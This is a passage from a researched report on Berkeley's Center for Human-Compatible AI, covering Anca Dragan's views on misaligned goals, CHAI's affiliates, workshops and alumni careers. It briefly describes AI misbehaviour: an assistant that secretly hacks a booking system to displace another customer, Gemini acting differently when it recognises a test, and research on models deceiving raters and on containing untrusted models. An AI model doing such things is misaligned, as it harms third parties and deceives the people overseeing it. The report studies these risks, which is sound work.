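Dragan's argument depends on whether models can pursue a goal coherently in situations unlike their training. She called this a big crux and said that if they can't, "we're okay". She thought models might acquire this ability just by learning to predict human behavior, since people plan and pursue goals. Further training would then only have to direct that ability toward a goal that looked good during training.

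She gave three ways a model could end up with the wrong goal. People may reward behavior they can't fully see. If a restaurant is full and the assistant hacks the booking system to replace another customer's name with the user's, the user sees a reservation and approves. Some harmful things, like the lava, may never come up in training. Others, such as persuasion, may be useful in small amounts but dangerous in large ones.

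When an audience member asked for a remedy, Dragan drew on CHAI's approach and said the machine should consider the full range of things people might want instead of settling on a single best guess. A model trained on examples where only a little persuasion was rewarded should then remain unsure whether people want a lot of it. She conceded that this does not help when the feedback is consistently biased. In the restaurant case, no value of β would solve the problem, because the user reliably approves something they would reject if they knew the facts.

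In July 2025 Dragan gave an invited lecture, *What to optimize for*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning. She presented her work on robot arms, self-driving cars and Gemini as one line of work. In all of it, she said, she had been improving a machine's score on some measure, while caring more about what the measure should be. That fairly describes her Berkeley papers, but it leaves out how much her idea of the danger had changed.

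### Her position in 2026

An undated speaker profile on FAR.AI's website lists Anca Dragan as Director, AI Safety and Alignment, at Google DeepMind and as a Berkeley professor. No dated public statement from late 2026 seems to confirm that she still holds the DeepMind role.

She may also have a role in post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. Conference Intel, a site with AI reviews of conference talks, says in *What to optimize for* that she "co-leads post-training for Gemini". Neither DeepMind's public statements nor her own biography confirms this. DeepMind has advertised a job that combines safety and post-training (*Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training*, 2026), and the site may have confused leading that kind of work with leading post-training as a whole.

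In August 2026, The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that Google was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View and that Hassabis, who had helped recruit Dragan, had moved to a strategic role as chairman. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people working on AI responsibility would move from DeepMind to the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and become less able to identify risks in new models.

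Despite the headline, this was probably not Dragan's organization. In May 2024, three months after DeepMind announced Dragan's appointment, Albergotti identified Helen King as DeepMind's senior director of responsibility, so the company had a separate leader for that work. There seems to be no report on whether the transfer included Dragan's teams or left them untouched.

### Influence and independence

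Dragan's move was arguably a success for CHAI. Russell had hoped to show industry a product improved by the center's approach, and one of his closest colleagues now had authority over the safety of a model Google was deploying. She also had allies there, including her former student Rohin Shah, who runs the AGI safety team.

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes that team's growing influence on Gemini. Its members once avoided Gemini's day-to-day problems, which they thought were poor guides to future risks. They now work closely with the teams that train the model, because they expect current systems to resemble those that will speed up AI research. They helped add probes to the deployed product to detect misuse from the model's internal activity, and they worked with Google's security staff to monitor AI agents inside the company. Their new approach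 is close to what Dragan told Wiggers in 2024 about the overlap between present and future risks. Shah and Farquhar don't mention her, though, so it is hard to say how much of the change was her doing.

The team studies how to read a model's written reasoning, how to contain a model that can't be trusted, and how to use debates between models to help people judge them. Little of this work looks like an assistance game, and none of the research areas in the summary is about keeping a machine uncertain of its objective. Dragan still recommended that approach in 2024, but it has not become a visible part of DeepMind's program. CHAI's influence there seems to come more from its people and their questions than from its central proposal.

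The move also had a downside for the university. CHAI has no product to sell, and its professors can criticize any company's models. Dragan is now responsible for the safety of Gemini, so her opinion of it can't serve as an outside assessment. In her 2024 talk, she said that labs "that used to care" about these risks needed to "start caring again", but she didn't name any.

DeepMind lets its safety researchers publish unflattering results. Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognized a test, because it treated it as a test of strategic skill. But they say their team has not published most of its work on debate or protections against severe risks. Academics would normally want to publish such work, and Berkeley students could then build on it. DeepMind's managers can also reorganize a safety team, as they did with the responsibility staff, while a tenured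 professor is much harder to move.

Nobody seems to have measured how much CHAI lost in papers or supervision when Dragan went on leave, but its loss of independence is easier to see. With Abbeel at Amazon, Russell is the only one of the founding investigators still on the Berkeley faculty who doesn't also have a senior post at an AI company.

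## Affiliates, students and alumni

CHAI's professors and staff are a small part of the group of people associated with it. Its affiliates have their main posts elsewhere, though Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt teach in Russell's department. CHAI's people page doesn't list duties, pay or a term for affiliates.

### Who the affiliates are

CHAI had 18 affiliate faculty in 2020. Russell added eight by the end of 2021, though one was already an affiliate, and four more by spring 2023. In September 2026 CHAI listed 30 affiliates, 14 of them at Berkeley, as well as two affiliated graduate students. The list includes former members of the center, such as Rosie Campbell, once its assistant director, and Scott Emmons, once a doctoral student.

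The word "affiliate" also had no fixed meaning. In 2022 Russell counted the author Brian Christian among the new "affiliate faculty", and Russell's section on affiliates' talks and honors covered Abbeel, an investigator, and Stray, an employee. Russell named all eight of that period's additions, who are all still on the page, but not the four from 2023. The number of affiliates evidently grew, though the exact increase is unclear from these counts.

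About half of the affiliates are computer scientists. Steinhardt studies how to keep machine learning reliable in conditions it wasn't trained on, and Song works on computer security. Many of the others come from fields that matter more when a machine serves many people instead of one. Among the philosophers, Lara Buchak studies how much weight people should give to risk, and Wesley Holliday studies voting and other ways of combining preferences. Gillian Hadfield, who trained in law and economics, writes about redesigning legal systems for rapid technological change. Marion Fourcade, a sociologist, studies new forms of social ranking in the digital economy.

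The psychologist Alison Gopnik introduced the idea of describing children's learning with Bayesian inference, in which a learner revises probabilities as evidence comes in. The machine in an assistance game learns about a person's preferences in the same way.

### A course and a book

In spring 2020 Russell taught a graduate course, "Foundations for Beneficial AI", with Buchak, Holliday and the economist Shachar Kariv. Its main subject was how to make decisions on behalf of many people. A starting point is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that everyone in a group has the same beliefs, that the group and its members all maximize expected utility, and that the group always prefers what every member prefers. Then the group must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

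Nishant Desai, Critch and Russell had extended the theorem in 2018 to people with different beliefs, and found that the weights can't stay fixed. Suppose a machine starts by giving two people equal weight. One puts the chance of rain at 80% and the other at 40%, and it rains. The machine multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to rain, so the better forecaster now has two-thirds of the weight. Both would agree to this in advance, because each expects to be the better forecaster. Whether people who predict badly should have less say over what a machine does for them is partly a philosophical question.

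The theorem came before the course, so the course did not produce it. The clearest benefit was to students. Russell said the center's graduate courses had drawn more of them into its work, including Jaime Fisac and Smitha Milli, and those who helped teach the courses said teaching improved their understanding of the field. This kind of teaching did not require formal affiliation, since Kariv is not on the current list of affiliates.

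Christian had been attending CHAI's seminars and workshops for more than three years when his book *The Alignment Problem* appeared in October 2020. The book describes how researchers, at CHAI and elsewhere, began looking for alternatives to machines with fixed objectives. Russell and two of the center's doctoral students, Rachel Freedman and Rohin Shah, gave him detailed technical comments. CHAI celebrated the launch with a public interview. The book was a finalist for a Los Angeles Times prize and later won Christian one of the first Schmidt awards for science communication from the US National Academies.

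Russell included the book in his 2020 list of the center's specific outputs. This overstates CHAI's role, since Christian wrote the book and CHAI provided access and advice. The comments presumably made the technical passages more accurate, but because of them the book is not an outsider's account of the center. Christian has since moved closer to research. At CHAI's workshop in June 2025, he spoke about the words rated highest and lowest by reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training.

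Other affiliates worked directly with the center's students. Moritz Hardt wrote two papers about online platforms with Milli in 2021, and Nika Haghtalab advises a doctoral student jointly with Russell. Jakob Foerster, now at Oxford, worked with Michael Dennis and an intern, Johannes Treutlein, on how separately trained machines could cooperate the first time they interact. Treutlein returned to CHAI as a doctoral student in 2022.

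### Seminars, internships and workshops

CHAI held two weekly seminars, one technical and one interdisciplinary. Speakers at the technical seminar included Steinhardt, another affiliate, Michael Littman of Brown University, and researchers from MIT, Duke and Stanford. According to Russell, the graduate students thought the informal side of the center was even more important to their training. They mentored one another, argued, and shared a building with the rest of BAIR until the pandemic sent them home.

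Internships brought in people from other universities, starting in 2017. CHAI (2020) offered each intern a research project with a mentor and a place at the seminars and the annual workshop. The 2023 call, *CHAI internship applications are open due Nov 13*, describes three stages of selection: a review of the application, an online programming test, and interviews with interested mentors. An undated list from CHAI names only seven mentors, which must have limited the number of places.

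The program later expanded beyond computer science. CHAI (2024) advertised a policy internship in which each intern would lead a project and publish the findings as first author. According to the AI-generated listing *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, internships in 2026 pay $5,000 a month in person or $3,500 a month remotely and usually last 12 to 16 weeks.

At least four of the doctoral students on CHAI's people page first came to the center as interns. One of them, Julian Yocum, studied at MIT under Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a CHAI graduate, before starting a doctorate at Berkeley in 2024.

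The annual workshop was the largest gathering. Attendance rose from 30 in 2017 to 50, then 90, and then 150 in 2020, when the meeting moved online. Over 150 people attended online in 2021, and nearly 145 attended in person in 2022 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast (CHAI, 2022). Over 200 came in 2023. (Russell dated the report that gives this figure 31 May, more than two weeks before the workshop, so someone must have added the passage later.) CHAI (2024) again reported over 200 attendees, the highest attendance to that point, and more than 60 speakers and panelists.

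There seems to be no published attendance figure for 2025 or for the tenth workshop in June 2026. For the tenth workshop, CHAI gave only the number of invitations.

In the workshop's early years, the organizers chose participants on the recommendations of past attendees and included some newcomers each year. In 2026, they invited anyone to submit a research poster and guaranteed a place to the presenter of each accepted poster, according to *CHAI 2026 workshop open call for posters*.

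The workshop talks covered much more than CHAI's own program. CHAI listed 47 talks for the June 2025 workshop, and at least 17 of the speakers were current or former members, counting affiliates and interns. Only one talk had assistance games in its title, and in it the doctoral student Cassidy Laidlaw discussed solving them at larger scale. Others were about language models that fake good behavior, mathematical guarantees of safety, and how to interpret a neural network's internal workings. By then the workshop was a meeting place for the whole AI safety field, which probably made it more useful to visitors but a poorer measure of how far Russell's approach had spread.

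### Where the students went

The people page lists 16 former doctoral students, including Emmons, who appears among the affiliates. Eight went to companies, five to AI safety nonprofits and three to universities. The table shows ten of the 16.

| Destination | Person | Doctoral years | Post | Earliest date for the post | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Assistant professor, MIT | July 2021 | April 2025 |
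| University | Jaime Fisac | 2013–2018 | Assistant professor, Princeton | 2020 or 2021 | People page |
| Company | Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Head of AGI safety team, Google DeepMind | Hired as a research scientist in 2020 | July 2026 |
| Company | Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Researcher, Google DeepMind | By spring 2023 | People page |
| Company | Scott Emmons | Not given | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Not given | People page |
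| Company | Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | Model safety team, OpenAI | By June 2025 | June 2025 |
| Company | Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | Technical staff, OpenAI | Not given | People page |
| Safety organization | Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | Co-founder and chief executive, FAR.AI | By spring 2023 | December 2025 |
| Safety organization | Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Director, Center for AI Safety | Not given | People page |
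| Safety organization | Lawrence Chan | Not given | Technical staff, METR | January 2023 | People page |

FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety do research and try to build the field, while METR tests what advanced models can do. *Singapore Alignment Workshop* (2025) lists Hadfield-Menell at MIT, and *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025) gives Gleave's position. Toyer spoke at the CHAI workshop in 2025 about his employer's work on making models harder to attack, and Shah co-wrote his team's July 2026 summary.

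For the other six, the people page as it stood in September 2026 is weaker evidence, because its alumni entries are no more reliable than the rest of the page. For instance, the heading of Hadfield-Menell's entry gives his MIT post, but the text below it still describes his July 2021 start as upcoming. Fisac's dates also conflict. Russell wrote in September 2020 that Fisac had begun at Princeton, but gave July 2021 as the start date in the next report. Russell also dated Fisac's doctorate to 2019, while the people page dates it to 2018.

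The three professors, Hadfield-Menell, Fisac and Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford, all began their doctorates before CHAI opened. None of the later students on the page has become a professor, but the page omits Andrea Bajcsy, whom Russell named among the center's recent graduates in 2023 and who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Two former postdocs also became professors, Karthika Mohan at Oregon State and Erdem Bıyık at the University of Southern California. Six of the 16 went into industry at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, where they can influence widely used systems but have less opportunity than professors to train students.

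Alumni have also built a network that overlaps with CHAI's. The CHAI graduate Vael Gates is head of community at Gleave's organization, which runs a weekly seminar in Berkeley. *FAR Seminar* lists Dragan as a past speaker. The organization also runs alignment workshops around the world, and Hadfield-Menell served with Gleave on the committee for the Singapore workshop. Partly because of CHAI alumni, students in Berkeley no longer have to go to CHAI to hear about AI safety.

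### How much credit belongs to CHAI

In 2020 Russell counted students "who received significant training from CHAI or CHAI PIs" (principal investigators) as alumni. This definition is generous, because those professors would have trained students without the center. He named Sadigh, Fisac, Hadfield-Menell and Shah.

Sadigh has the weakest connection to CHAI of the group. She started her doctorate in 2012 in the laboratory of another Berkeley professor, Shankar Sastry, and came to CHAI through a collaboration with Dragan. She graduated in 2017, only a year after the center opened. By Russell's count, 33 of the 44 papers she had written since July 2016 were directly related to CHAI's goals. One of them addressed a weakness in the rule that Dragan used to interpret human choices: the rule treats mistakes as random. The paper instead used a model from behavioral economics in which people misjudge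 risks in consistent ways. In user studies, this model predicted people's poor choices more accurately.

That work fits CHAI's program well, but the shared topic doesn't prove influence. Bıyık, a co-author of the paper and Sadigh's doctoral student at Stanford, later moved in the other direction, coming to Berkeley as a postdoc with Russell and Dragan.

CHAI can claim more credit for Fisac, whose interest began when he took Russell's 2016 course, and the most for Hadfield-Menell, whose work on the assistance game was central to the center's research. When he applied for professorships, Hadfield-Menell gave a talk on the risks of misaligned AI and CHAI's alternative. As far as Russell knew, no major university had hired anyone on the basis of such a talk before.

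Shah had been studying programming languages. He joined CHAI in 2017, after becoming convinced that AI safety was important, and it gave him advisers and colleagues in the field. While there he started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of research. By 2020 it had more than 1,700 subscribers, and its team of 12 had summarized almost 1,500 papers.

Affiliates deserve much of the credit for Hendrycks's work. Russell's 2022 report lists four of Hendrycks's papers from three conferences in 2021, including a widely used test of language models' knowledge. Song and Steinhardt co-wrote all four, and no CHAI faculty investigator is an author on any of them. Hendrycks is one of the center's most prominent graduates if affiliates count as part of it; otherwise, his main link is that he was a student there.

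Credit for Gleave's research can be hard to divide between CHAI and FAR.AI. In 2020 Gleave, Dennis, Russell and others trained programs to defeat game-playing opponents that had seemed robust. The attackers won by behaving in ways that looked almost random, which confused their opponents. In 2023 Gleave, Dennis, Russell and others did the same to Go programs stronger than any human, using a strategy that Russell said no person would fall for. Russell called it CHAI research, but Gleave had moved to FAR.AI by then. The idea began at CHAI, and the later result probably belongs to both.

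Almost all the affiliate journal articles Russell lists in the 2023 report are by Tom Lenaerts, on collective decisions and evolutionary game theory. The list also includes two by Hadfield, one on legal markets and one on auditing algorithms for bias. No CHAI investigator is listed as a co-author on any of them. These publications suggest that the affiliates were mostly doing research they would have done anyway. CHAI gave them an audience and some contact with its students.

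One of the center's two pieces of evidence that it had changed what people did was that more applicants to BAIR's doctoral program were mentioning CHAI in their statements. A record six new students joined in fall 2020 to work with Russell and Dragan. This is plausible evidence that CHAI attracted students to Berkeley, but Russell gave no applicant numbers, and the admissions committee that noticed the trend included several CHAI investigators.

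Russell also reported that a little over half of the participants in the 2020 workshop said they had made significant changes to their work because of it. He did not say how many people answered. If all 150 did, the workshop affected more than 75 people, which would be remarkable for an online meeting, but if only 60 did, the figure would be a little over 30. He also didn't say what counted as a significant change. The organizers had chosen most of the participants for their existing interest in reducing risks from AI, which made them easier to influence than the mainstream researchers Russell most wanted to persuade.

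Many other students from the same Berkeley laboratory would have had good offers from AI companies in these years, and nobody seems to have compared them with CHAI's graduates. A job at Google DeepMind or OpenAI is therefore weak evidence of the center's influence. What graduates choose to work on is better evidence. Shah and Toyer work on safety teams. Emmons has studied how training on human ratings can teach a model to deceive people when it has information they lack, which is close to the problem in Dragan's restaurant example. Dennis is known mainly for methods that automatically create training environments for learning programs, which are useful whether or not the programs are safe.
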